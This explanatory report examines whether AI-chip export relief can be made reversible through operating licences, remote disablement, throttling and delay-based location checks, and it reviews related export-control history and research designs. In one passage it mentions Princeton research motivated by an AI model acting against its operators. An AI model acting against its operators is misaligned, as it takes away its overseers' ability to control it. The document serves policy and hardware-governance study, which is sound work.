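# Revocable licensing built into AI chips: can relief from export controls be made reversible?

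## Why chips already sold are hard to take back

Revocable licensing would mean selling AI chips abroad in a form that the seller or its government could later switch off. These chips are data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H20, H200 or Blackwell, on which companies train and run AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the strongest ones to China since 2022, citing their use in military systems and in advanced AI development. A US government could loosen the restrictions in exchange for Chinese commitments on AI, but China could drop those commitments at any time and keep the chips.

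A US company needs the government's permission, called an export licence, to ship a controlled chip abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. The section of the export regulations titled *Revocation or suspension of licenses* allows BIS to revoke any export licence "in whole or in part, without notice", and to stop a shipment at any stage of the process. These powers apply only to goods that have not arrived. A chip already installed in Shanghai can keep running without further permission, as long as it has electricity, cooling and software.

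The difficulty of taking back sold chips limits a common argument for regulating AI through hardware. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are detectable, countable, made by very few firms, and "excludable", meaning that a government can physically keep them from someone. Exclusion is easiest before the sale. The paper lists "hardware-based remote enforcement" among the mechanisms that might extend exclusion beyond that point, though its contributors disagree about which of the listed mechanisms would be desirable.

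US export controls still apply after delivery because BIS also regulates re-exports and transfers within a country. A Chinese buyer who resells a controlled chip without permission therefore breaks US law, but the chip works just as well for the new owner. In October 2023, Century Litong delivered servers containing Nvidia's H800 to a supercomputing centre in Shanghai, when US rules still allowed sales of that chip to China. The United States restricted the H800 that same autumn. Century Litong now operates the centre under a $54 million lease from AVIC, China's state aerospace and defence conglomerate, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026).

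Even chips bought without a required licence can stay in service. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance confirming that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China need an export licence. Firms that had bought chips without one could keep operating them until further notice, according to *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. The institute's analyst Jack Burnham urged the department to begin revoking access to those chips but did not explain how it could.

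### What happened with the H20 and the H200

Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market, to stay under earlier US limits. On 14 April 2025 the Trump administration barred its sale anyway, and Nvidia expected to take a $5.5 billion charge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025). In July the administration reversed its decision, and Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licences "will be granted". The company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. At the end of August Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that Washington had still not put that payment into any regulation, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025).

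Export relief led to few H20 sales. BIS issued some H20 licences from July, but Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended that month. By then the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, had summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip, meaning hidden ways to reach or control it without the owner's consent. H20 sales in the following quarter were only about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's results. The bar had cost Nvidia billions of dollars, but the H20s that Chinese firms had received before April stayed in their data centres and kept working.

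On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a considerably stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The administration then imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such chips when they pass through the United States. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that collecting the money this way may avoid a legal ban on charging fees for export licence applications.

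The formal change came on 15 January 2026 with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. An exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- the total processing performance of the product sent to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received;
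- American customers will not have to wait longer because of the exports;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples of every shipment before it leaves.

A few conditions apply after delivery. For instance, the buyer must screen remote users of the chips, and a buyer that rents out computing power must not pass models trained on the chips to users the exporter has not disclosed. BIS collects these commitments before the chips ship, and none of them gives BIS a way to find a delivered H200 or stop it from working.

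It is harder to establish how many H200s went to China than how many could have gone. On 19 November 2026, in an unusual step, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and 11 May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868 (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, split evenly between Nvidia and AMD, and 75,000 Nvidia chips for Alibaba. However, the records mark the approved orders as "not shipped". In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licences (FDD, 2026, *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers*).

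Sales then picked up. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of revenue from China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 for licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Most of the hardware still had not reached its users. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, while several large Chinese internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each. That quarter's revenue cannot cover most of the stockpile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200.

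On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* noted, and Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent. The halt did not affect chips that Chinese companies had already installed, just as the April 2025 bar had not affected the H20s they already had.

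### Relief, defection and withdrawal

None of those decisions was part of an agreement about AI. Suppose the United States and China did reach one, agreeing not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing and to let inspectors into their largest data centres. In return, the United States lets Chinese firms buy 480,000 H200-class chips, 20,000 a month for two years. Relief here means a loosening of export controls, like this one, that lets a country buy chips it could not buy before.

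Eighteen months into the agreement, China turns the inspectors away and starts a training run above the limit. This is defection, which means breaking the agreement under which relief was given. The United States responds with withdrawal, which means taking the relief back. Withdrawal can apply to future shipments, to chips already delivered, or to both. If the United States can only revoke export licences, it can hold back the 120,000 chips still to come, but the 360,000 already delivered keep running, quite possibly on the forbidden training run.

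When the two governments sign, the seller can threaten to withhold all 480,000 chips. After a year it can withhold only half of them, and after two years none, so a buyer who intends to break the agreement does best to wait for the last delivery. If the seller could revoke licenses for delivered chips, the threat of revocation would grow with every shipment.

A seller can reduce this problem without new technology. It can deliver chips in small batches, though that also makes the relief less valuable to the buyer. It can also offer the prospect of better chips. The H200 is already well behind Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin generations, which the United States still bars from China, and a buyer hoping for those has a reason to keep to the agreement. The strength of that incentive depends on how soon China's own chipmakers catch up. The United States could also break the agreement itself, or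 simply change its mind, as the Trump administration did twice over the H20 within three months, and a power to stop delivered chips would work equally well in those cases.

### Three technical levers

Proposals for extending withdrawal to delivered chips draw on three mechanisms, which a seller could use separately or together.

Location verification means checking, remotely or by inspection, roughly where a chip is. Its main use is against diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported chip to a place or user that the export licence does not allow. It does much less against defection. In the scenario above, all 360,000 chips could be in the declared buildings, held by the declared owners, and pass every location check while training the forbidden model. Location verification is still the measure closest to general use. In early December 2026, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Nvidia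 would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track where its processors are. She also reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking exported chips, to the annual defence package.

An operating licence is a digitally signed file that lets one particular chip do a set amount of work, after which the chip needs a new one. An export licence is granted by BIS to a company for a transaction that may involve tens of thousands of chips, and it has no further effect on the chips once they arrive. The two are independent, so BIS could revoke an export licence while the chips shipped under it kept receiving operating licences, or the issuer of operating licences could stop renewing them while the export licence stayed in force.

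Remote disablement means sending a command that turns off or slows a chip in someone else's possession. Critics and the US bills on the subject call it a "kill switch".

A chip with a remote switch runs until it receives a command to stop, while a chip with an expiring operating licence stops unless the licence is renewed. If a defecting government disconnected its data centres from the outside world, which would be an obvious first move, chips with a remote switch would keep running because the shutdown command could not reach them. Chips with expiring licences would stop once they used up their allowance, because they could not receive a renewal. In offline licensing, the chip enforces this limit itself, without a network connection.

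Expiring licences cut off chips only after a delay. If each licence covers 90 days of full-time work and renewal dates are evenly spread, the average chip has 45 days of work left when the seller stops renewing. Across 360,000 chips, that equals the output of about 44,000 chips running for a year, which the owner can use at any time. Shorter licences shrink this reserve but require all buyers to renew more often, including those who have kept their word.

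Operating licences and remote switches also fail in different ways. If the issuer of operating licences goes bankrupt, loses its keys or gets stuck in a bureaucratic dispute, an honest customer's data centre shuts down. The same failures would leave chips with a remote switch running, but an intruder who gained control of the switch could shut down every chip connected to it.

### Signing keys, secure boot and attestation

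Revocable licensing depends on a few ideas from computer security, the most basic of which is the digital signature. A signing key is a long secret number paired with a public one. The holder of the secret number can sign a file, and anyone with the public number can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the file since. Nobody can use the public number to produce new signatures, so a chip can carry the maker's public number and use it to check the maker's files without containing anything that would help an attacker forge a signature.

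Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and manages things like its clock speed and power. When the power comes on, a small program fixed in the silicon checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and loads it only if the maker signed it. That piece checks the next one, and so on until the chip is running. An operating licence depends on this process, called secure boot, because the firmware (or a circuit it controls) reads the licence, checks the issuer's signature and counts the work done. Without secure boot, the owner could load altered firmware with the licence check removed. The licence also has to name the chip it is for, or a buyer could copy one file to a thousand machines.

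Attestation works in the other direction, with the chip signing and an outsider checking. Each chip is made with its own secret key, and the maker vouches for the matching public key. The outsider sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed message containing that number and a fingerprint of the firmware it is running. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot replay an old answer. The outsider then knows that the chip is genuine, which chip it is, and whether it is running the approved firmware. The exchange does not reveal where the chip is or what it is computing, so verifying its location requires a further measurement.

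The damage from a leak depends on which of these secrets gets out. An attacker who extracts a single chip's key can impersonate that chip. An attacker with the key that signs firmware could write firmware that skips the licence check, and every chip of that model would load it. An attacker with the key that signs operating licences could renew them indefinitely. A leak of either signing key is hard to repair once the chips are abroad, because the matching public key may be permanently fixed in their silicon and the owner has no reason to accept an update that restores the lock.

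## Proposals for chips that stop working without a renewed licence

In January 2024 two US research organisations proposed that AI chips should need a periodically renewed licence to run. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called this an operating licence. A RAND Corporation report by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues, on technical features that might exempt AI chips from export controls, called it offline licensing. James Petrie turned the idea into a detailed design later that year. Work published in 2025 and 2026 has mostly made these licensing systems harder to defeat or changed what happens when a licence runs out.

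Aarne, Fist and Withers pointed out that broad export controls take customers away from US chipmakers and give other countries a reason to build supply chains without American parts, and that smugglers get chips through anyway. They argued that if a government could withdraw a chip's permission to run, it could control particular users and uses instead of whole countries.

The owner would know about the licence and install each renewal issued by the manufacturer or a regulator, much as a company renews the key to commercial software. The CNAS researchers stressed that this requires neither secret monitoring nor a backdoor. They suggested that an issuer might refuse to renew if the owner had acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement or would not take part in a legally required verification process. China's refusal to admit inspectors, in the scenario above, would be a similar case.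 The researchers expected the licences to be used first for export enforcement and later for international agreements on training AI models.

Many of the parts needed for such chips already exist. iPhones use on-chip security to block unauthorised applications, and Google uses it to check remotely that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on its processors, a scheme called On Demand. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites this scheme as a working commercial precedent. However, Intel's customers are not hostile states, and Aarne, Fist and Withers warned that commercial security features rarely have to withstand a well-funded attacker who holds the hardware.

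The RAND design, as O'Gara and colleagues describe it, has three parts: the licence, a meter that tracks how much work the chip has done, and a "throttling action" that limits the chip when it has no valid licence. The meter could count hours, energy, arithmetic operations, or data sent to memory or to other chips. This choice determines which work the licence limits. A meter on the links between chips would mostly affect jobs spread over many chips, such as training a large model, and would barely limit single-chip work.

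RAND also proposed a "fixed set", which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) summarises as a network restriction that keeps chips from forming large clusters. The restriction applies from the first day and does not change, so it might make an export less risky, but it gives the seller nothing to withdraw if the buyer breaks an agreement.

### How Petrie's licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, looked for the simplest licensing scheme that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update, including to chips it had already sold. His meter counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Every AI chip can count its cycles, and the count closely follows the time the chip has spent running. The meter doesn't distinguish between kinds of computing, because the licence only has to enable or disable the chip.

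Each licence is a small file that contains a number of clock cycles, the ID of the one chip it is for, and its own ID, which increases with each new licence. The regulator signs the file, and the chip checks that signature with a public key stored in its firmware. The owner cannot replace the key without invalidating the maker's signature on the firmware.

The chip then works through the following steps:

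1. At start-up, the chip goes through secure boot and also checks that the firmware's version number is at or above a stored minimum. The minimum stops the owner from going back to older, genuine firmware that has no licence check.
2. The firmware looks for a licence in the chip's memory. It checks that the device ID matches, that the licence ID is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
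3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error, asks for a new licence and does no computing.
4. If a licence passes, the firmware permanently records its ID, adds the cycles to the meter and lets the chip run normally.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The firmware records the licence's ID before any work begins, so an owner cannot reuse a licence by cutting the power halfway through. A shutdown also clears the meter, so the owner loses any remaining allowance.

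None of these steps needs a network connection, because the chip and the file contain everything required for the checks. The operator of an isolated data centre could email a list of device IDs to the regulator and carry the licences in on a storage device. Petrie suggested that regulators decide who gets licences and chipmakers only distribute them, since a chipmaker might hesitate to refuse its customers.

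The regulator withdraws permission by not issuing the next licence, so it does not have to contact or locate the chip. A smuggled or resold chip would still need licences, and someone would have to apply for them using its device ID.

### How long a licence should last

In Petrie's example, a licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a data-centre chip, it would last about 6.8 days of continuous running. A seller who wanted to withdraw relief quickly would choose a short term like this, but the chip's memory may not allow it.

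The chip has to record which licences it has used. If it kept the list in ordinary flash memory, the owner could copy the memory before using a licence, restore the copy afterwards and use the same licence again. Petrie therefore proposed recording each used licence in eFuses, microscopic fuses that the chip can burn once and nobody can restore. Some chips already use eFuses to store the minimum firmware version. Petrie guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused eFuses.

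If each licence burns one fuse, the number of spare fuses sets the shortest possible licence term. Over a five-year life, 20 fuses allow a renewal every 91 days and 100 allow one every 18 days. The table applies this to the 360,000 chips that China had received when it broke the agreement in the earlier scenario. The last column assumes full-time use, evenly spread renewal dates and no spare licences. A chip-year is the output of one chip running for a year.

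| Fuses available for licences | Length of each licence | Licences issued per year | Work left when renewals stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91 days | 1.4 million | 45,000 chip-years |
| 100 | 18 days | 7.2 million | 9,000 chip-years |
| 268 | 6.8 days | 19 million | 3,400 chip-years |
| about 1,800 | 1 day | 131 million | 500 chip-years |

Restarts make the shortage of fuses worse, because every restart uses up a licence. A chip with 20 fuses that was shut down once a month for maintenance would run out after 20 months and could not accept another licence. The designer would have to reserve fuses for restarts and so make each licence last longer, or keep the record somewhere else.

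Petrie proposed a way around the limit for chips that lack secure memory. When such a chip starts up, it generates a request containing fresh random data, which the owner sends to the regulator to sign. A reply to an old request will not match a new one, so the chip needs no record of past licences. This still works without a live connection, but every restart requires a message out of the data centre, and the chip sits idle until the reply arrives.

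Shorter terms also put more strain on honest buyers. A company with 10,000 chips on 18-day licences would load 200,000 licence files a year. Software could handle most of that, and Petrie suggested letting each chip store several licences to avoid interruptions. Spares would protect an honest owner from the issuer's mistakes, but they would give a defecting owner the same extra time. With 91-day terms, one spare per chip would raise the average time a chip keeps working after a cut-off from 46 days to 137.

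### Hoarded licences

Petrie's licence runs out after a set amount of work, and an unused one stays valid indefinitely. Suppose a regulator sends every chip a 6.8-day licence each week, and an owner leaves some chips switched off. After a year, each idle chip has 52 unused licences, enough to run continuously for almost a year after the regulator stops issuing them. The owner has lost a year of output from those chips, and they are a year older. But for a government planning a forbidden training run, choosing when the computing happens may be worth more than what it lost.

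As a remedy, Petrie proposed that regulators require attestation before issuing more licences. The chip would send a signed statement of which licences it had used, and the regulator would withhold the next licence until the last was used up. In his design a chip loads only one licence at a time, so the owner could not build up the meter by loading several in advance. An owner could hold at most the remainder of the current licence plus any spares the regulator allowed.

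To prevent a buyer from stockpiling licences, the attestation report must cover licence use as well as firmware. Petrie rated this feature as medium importance, below secure boot and tamper-resistant memory. That ranking makes sense for thieves and smugglers, who have no steady supply of licences to save. Under an agreement between governments, however, the buyer receives licences for as long as it appears to comply. Without reports on licence use, there is no limit on how much computing the buyer could still do with saved licences after the supplier stops issuing new ones.

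An expiry date would also prevent hoarding, but a chip can only enforce a date if it has a clock the owner cannot change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable real-time clock among the desirable features of a processor that enforces rules on an AI chip. That clock would have to keep running while the chip had no power, or an owner could stop it by unplugging the chip. A meter that counts clock cycles avoids this problem because it only has to work while the chip is running.

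### Why later designs kept the expiring licence

A command to disable a chip can act within seconds, but it may never reach a chip that is hidden, shielded or offline. For that reason, the second design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), like the first, is a "deadman's switch", which lets the chip work only if it has recently received permission. A seller could put both mechanisms on one chip, using the command for chips it can reach and letting permission expire on the rest.

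Petrie's 2024 design uses one piece of firmware to check the licence, so an attacker who defeats that check unlocks the chip. The 2025 version spreads the check across thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks. Each block controls a small but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and keeps its own allowance of operations. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls with every operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip, and the overall computation goes wrong. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

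Petrie estimated that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip of the same generation as the H200. The blocks could still complicate the chip's layout, and a flaw in them could shut out legitimate users.

Each block generates a 128-bit random number, and the issuer signs a licence valid only for that number. The blocks therefore need no record of used licences, so the number of fuses no longer limits how short a licence term can be. Petrie also sketched blocks that count licences in fuses, as a safeguard against faulty random-number generators, and calculated that 2,000 bits per block would cover daily licences for five years.

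Requests containing fresh random numbers make it much harder to save up licence files, but owners could still hoard allowance. A block's allowance falls with operations performed, so an owner could keep a chip powered but idle while new licences added to its balance. To prevent this, the issuer would have to check how much each chip had used, or the designer would have to cap the balance.

The exchange also sends more data out of the data centre. Petrie put the amount at about 10 kilobytes, presumably for each chip's set of random numbers, and acknowledged that operators of isolated data centres might see this as a way to leak secrets. He suggested licences lasting several days, so that an operator could restore a broken connection or carry the files by hand.

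### Leases that pause a chip

In November 2026, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues at Texas A&M University proposed much shorter permissions in *5G CATS*. Their design puts a 5G radio inside the chip's package and gives the chip a signed "execution lease" each time it passes a check that it is at an approved site. The chip halts when the lease lapses and resumes after the next successful check. If someone cuts the radio link, the chip stops when its current lease runs out.

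5G CATS uses leases because permanent disablement would eventually destroy honest chips. An earlier scheme called PowerCATS, which communicates over the power line, overwrites a key after a failed check, and the chip can never start again. Any timing check strict enough to be useful sometimes rejects an honest chip, and 5G CATS sets its threshold to reject about one honest reply in a thousand. If the check ran hourly and erased the key on failure, an honest chip would last about six weeks on average. With leases, a mistaken rejection disables the chip for at most one lease period. To catch a chip that fails often but still passes enough checks to keep working, the verifier flags any chip that fails nine or more of its last 1,000 checks. Rajaraman and colleagues calculated that an honest chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching nine, if its failures are independent.

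Leases could make withdrawal almost immediate, but unlike Petrie's designs, they need a continuous connection. Every approved site would need its own 5G cell, run by a licensed carrier rather than the chip's owner. China's main carriers are state-owned, so under an agreement with China the carrier and the chip's owner could answer to the same government. The group has tested the scheme only in simulation, with one device per cell, whereas a real cell might serve thousands of chips.

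### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A chip does not have to shut down when its licence expires. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that keeps running at reduced capacity until its owner gets a new licence. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest a "baseline ruleset", a simple and restrictive set of rules that the chip falls back on when its licence expires. An honest owner whose renewal got lost would then have slow chips for a while instead of none, and a seller could respond to a minor breach without shutting down a country's data centres.

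In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) worked out how to slow a chip by restricting its access to on-chip memory. They were mainly concerned about an AI model that acts against its operators. They pointed out that a full shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip.

A simulation modelled an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, running typical language-model calculations. Cutting a shared cache, which holds recently used data, to an eighth of its size reduced the speed of processing prompts by up to 80 per cent and barely affected the speed of writing replies. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced the speed of writing replies by 80 per cent and had almost no effect on processing prompts. The restrictions took full effect within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second,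 and needed fewer than roughly 10,000 extra storage elements on the chip.

These results are for running models, whereas the agreement in the earlier scenario limits training. A seller who wanted to slow every kind of work would have to combine several restrictions or lower the chip's clock speeds. Ma and colleagues set the second option aside because it affects all kinds of work, but that would not be a drawback for a government withdrawing relief. GPUs also normally already have circuits for changing clock speeds.

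Slowing the chips also leaves the buyer with a lot of computing power. If all 360,000 chips lost 80 per cent of their speed, they would still do the work of 72,000 at full speed. Like any other outside command, an instruction to slow down fails if the signal is blocked, and Ma and colleagues accept that an adversary may try to block it. A chip that slows down automatically when its licence expires avoids this weakness.

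### How soon, and why a chipmaker would build it

Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a firmware-only proof of concept in about three months and a sturdier version in six. In the best case, both new chips and those already sold could have the lock within a year. He expected this to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to recognise a particular kind of work. His main evidence that existing chips could support the lock was Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which describes secure boot and protection against old firmware. The length of a licence depends on how much secure memory is free for recording licences, which the brief does not state.

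Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that stronger hardware would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years of serious work, mostly to make chips resist physical tampering. In the meantime, they proposed starting with firmware licences, tied to the terms of the export licence, for chips going to places with a high risk of diversion. The next step would be chips that show visible signs of tampering, for buyers who allow occasional inspections. An agreement with China would need some of the strongest protection, because a government that had openly broken the agreement would no longer have to hide its attempts to bypass the licensing.

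The designs of 2025 and 2026 have yet to produce a working lock on an AI chip. Petrie's security blocks exist on paper, and the Texas and Princeton groups relied on simulations. The closest thing to a demonstration came in November 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks, and the start-up Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model (Fist 2024, citing Wired). Because the lock applied only to that model, a buyer could have run a different one on the same processor.

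The delay matters because chipmakers keep selling chips without the feature. O'Gara and colleagues therefore saw particular value in methods that work on existing hardware. Petrie's firmware could in principle work on existing chips, but their owners would have to install it. He suggested making the update a condition of a chip's warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. An agreement could similarly require China to update its old chips, and prove it by attestation, before receiving new ones. Since the update would let another government stop chips that now run freely, the new chips would have to be worth a good deal more than the old ones.

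The incentive for chipmakers is access to markets. Petrie argued that Nvidia and its competitors might build the lock if it let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise block, including customers in China. Aarne, Fist and Withers wanted the Commerce Department to make "advance export market commitments", promising firms better access to export markets if they added a specified set of security features. For example, the department might relax its presumption of denial for lower-risk Chinese customers, at no cost to the taxpayer.

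BIS dropped that presumption for the H200 in January 2026 without requiring an operating licence on the chip, so chipmakers received much of the proposed reward without building the licensing mechanism. To persuade them to build it now, the US government would have to offer to allow sales it still forbids, such as those of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

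## How a chip's location can be checked, and what that shows

No chipmaker sells an AI chip with an expiring operating licence, but Nvidia already offers software that estimates where its chips are. US lawmakers want such checks mainly to catch smuggling. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total.

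Usually a shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on to China. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described this route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025). On 1 October 2026 the United States arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of AI servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

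### Timing a signal

Satellite positioning is a poor way to check a chip's location because GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre and can be faked, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Brass and Aarne (2024) concluded in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* that the most promising approach was delay-based location verification, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

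A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip an attestation challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the signal has to go out and back, each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometres between the landmark and the chip.

Suppose a data centre in Singapore buys a chip, and smugglers take it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A message from a landmark in Singapore and the chip's reply would then travel 5,200 kilometres in total, which takes at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. If a valid reply arrives over fibre in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in Shenzhen. Even by radio, at about 300,000 kilometres a second, the round trip to Shenzhen would take more than 17 milliseconds.

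The 5-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 500 kilometres of Singapore, so it could also be in Kuala Lumpur or much of eastern Sumatra. A second landmark narrows the area. If one in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres from Singapore, gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur and cannot be in Singapore. Each landmark defines a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

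An owner can slow a reply down, for instance by sending it through a distant server, but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. Added delay only widens the circle of possible locations, and a reply that takes 200 milliseconds could have come from anywhere on Earth. A smuggler in Shenzhen can therefore hide where a chip is but cannot use delay to make it appear to be in Singapore. Joseph Hoefer, who opposes mandatory chip tracking, objected that owners could easily route location signals through proxy networks (Hoefer 2025, *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*). This is a good objection to systems that rely on an internet address, but in a delay-based system a proxy adds time and so cannot falsely confirm that a chip is in a permitted place.

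Honest owners can also have slow connections, so a slow reply is weak evidence of smuggling. An unsigned design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious pattern persists.

### How precise the estimate is

Replies take longer than the fibre limit implies, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. To correct for this, the design note proposes that landmarks time messages to one another over known distances. These timings would be used to plot a curve of how far away a machine is likely to be for a given delay, set so that about 95 per cent of the observed cases fall within it. Each landmark would then message the chip about 20 times and use the fastest reply, which is least affected by congestion.

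The calibrated estimate is tighter but less certain. Suppose the curve puts a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds within 600 kilometres, while the fibre limit allows 1,000. An owner with a private line faster than ordinary internet traffic could answer in that time from 900 kilometres away, and the chip would wrongly appear to be within 600. A verifier can avoid this error by using only the fibre limit, but this gives a larger circle in which the chip could be.

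The note cites a 2022 experiment by Kohls and Diaz that located computers in Europe with a median error under 100 kilometres, using 80 landmarks. Sheng and colleagues got similar precision in the United States using 450 landmarks. That is easily precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen. The margin is smaller for Taiwan, because the strait between it and mainland China is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, a difference of 1.3 milliseconds in response time. The note recommends more landmarks near such borders, and possibly digitally signed satellite signals, such as those of Europe's Galileo system, which the owner would have to install an antenna to receive.

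### What would defeat the check

The check locates whatever device holds the chip's secret key, so its strength depends on how well the chip protects that key. If someone extracted the key and put it in a computer in Singapore, that computer could answer promptly for a chip running in Shenzhen. A computer without the key would have to forward each challenge to the real chip, and the extra delay would reveal the substitution.

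Most AI chips also cannot handle the exchange alone, so an ordinary processor in the same server passes the messages along. According to the design note, this processor must not be able to copy the chip's credentials or use them remotely. One line of research, which includes *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), aims to recognise individual chips by quirks in their hardware, which are harder to copy than a stored number.

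An attacker could also take over the landmarks, whose clocks and positions the calculation relies on. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that someone who controls one or more landmarks can falsify the travel times directly. The method of Sheng and colleagues tolerates a limited fraction of compromised landmarks.

The simplest way to evade a location check is never to connect the chip. The check works only once the chip is installed and on a network, so it cannot track chips through ports and warehouses, where much of the smuggling happens. It could still reveal a loss if each buyer had to register its chips and bring them online by a fixed date. A chip that missed the date would prompt an inquiry, but it might already be in China by then.

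### Trials on real chips

At least one team has built a working demonstration on Nvidia's H100, with landmarks on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service for running software on Google's servers. Transformer, which reported the design, did not name the team or give the error in the location estimates. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. It shows that an existing chip can take part in the exchange and that the landmarks can be rented computers, but not how often the method would wrongly flag an honest owner.

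For cloud chips, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the true location and 11 false ones around the world against measured delays. The delays fitted the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones, but timing alone could not exclude the other two. One of the 169 computers that responded to messages appeared to answer faster than light could travel, because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. The method discards such outliers.

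Reuters reported in May 2025 that Google has tracked the location of its own AI chips for security. But Google controls both the chips and the buildings they are in, so this is much easier than checking the location of chips held by a customer who may want to deceive the seller.

Nobody has shown the method working across hundreds of thousands of chips with uncooperative owners. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a US policy group, calls chip geolocation brittle and untested at scale. Nvidia may be less doubtful in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could meet its location requirements, though never in writing (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)). Nvidia did not confirm his account.

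### Signals, inspections and sworn statements

Besides timing a chip's replies to signals, a checker can inspect the chip in person or rely on its owner's statement. In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judged signals and physical inspections to be the two best methods, with signals the more cost-effective. They recommended a signal-based system backed by a small number of inspections. They ranked sworn statements from companies, which the Chip Security Act would also accept, below both.

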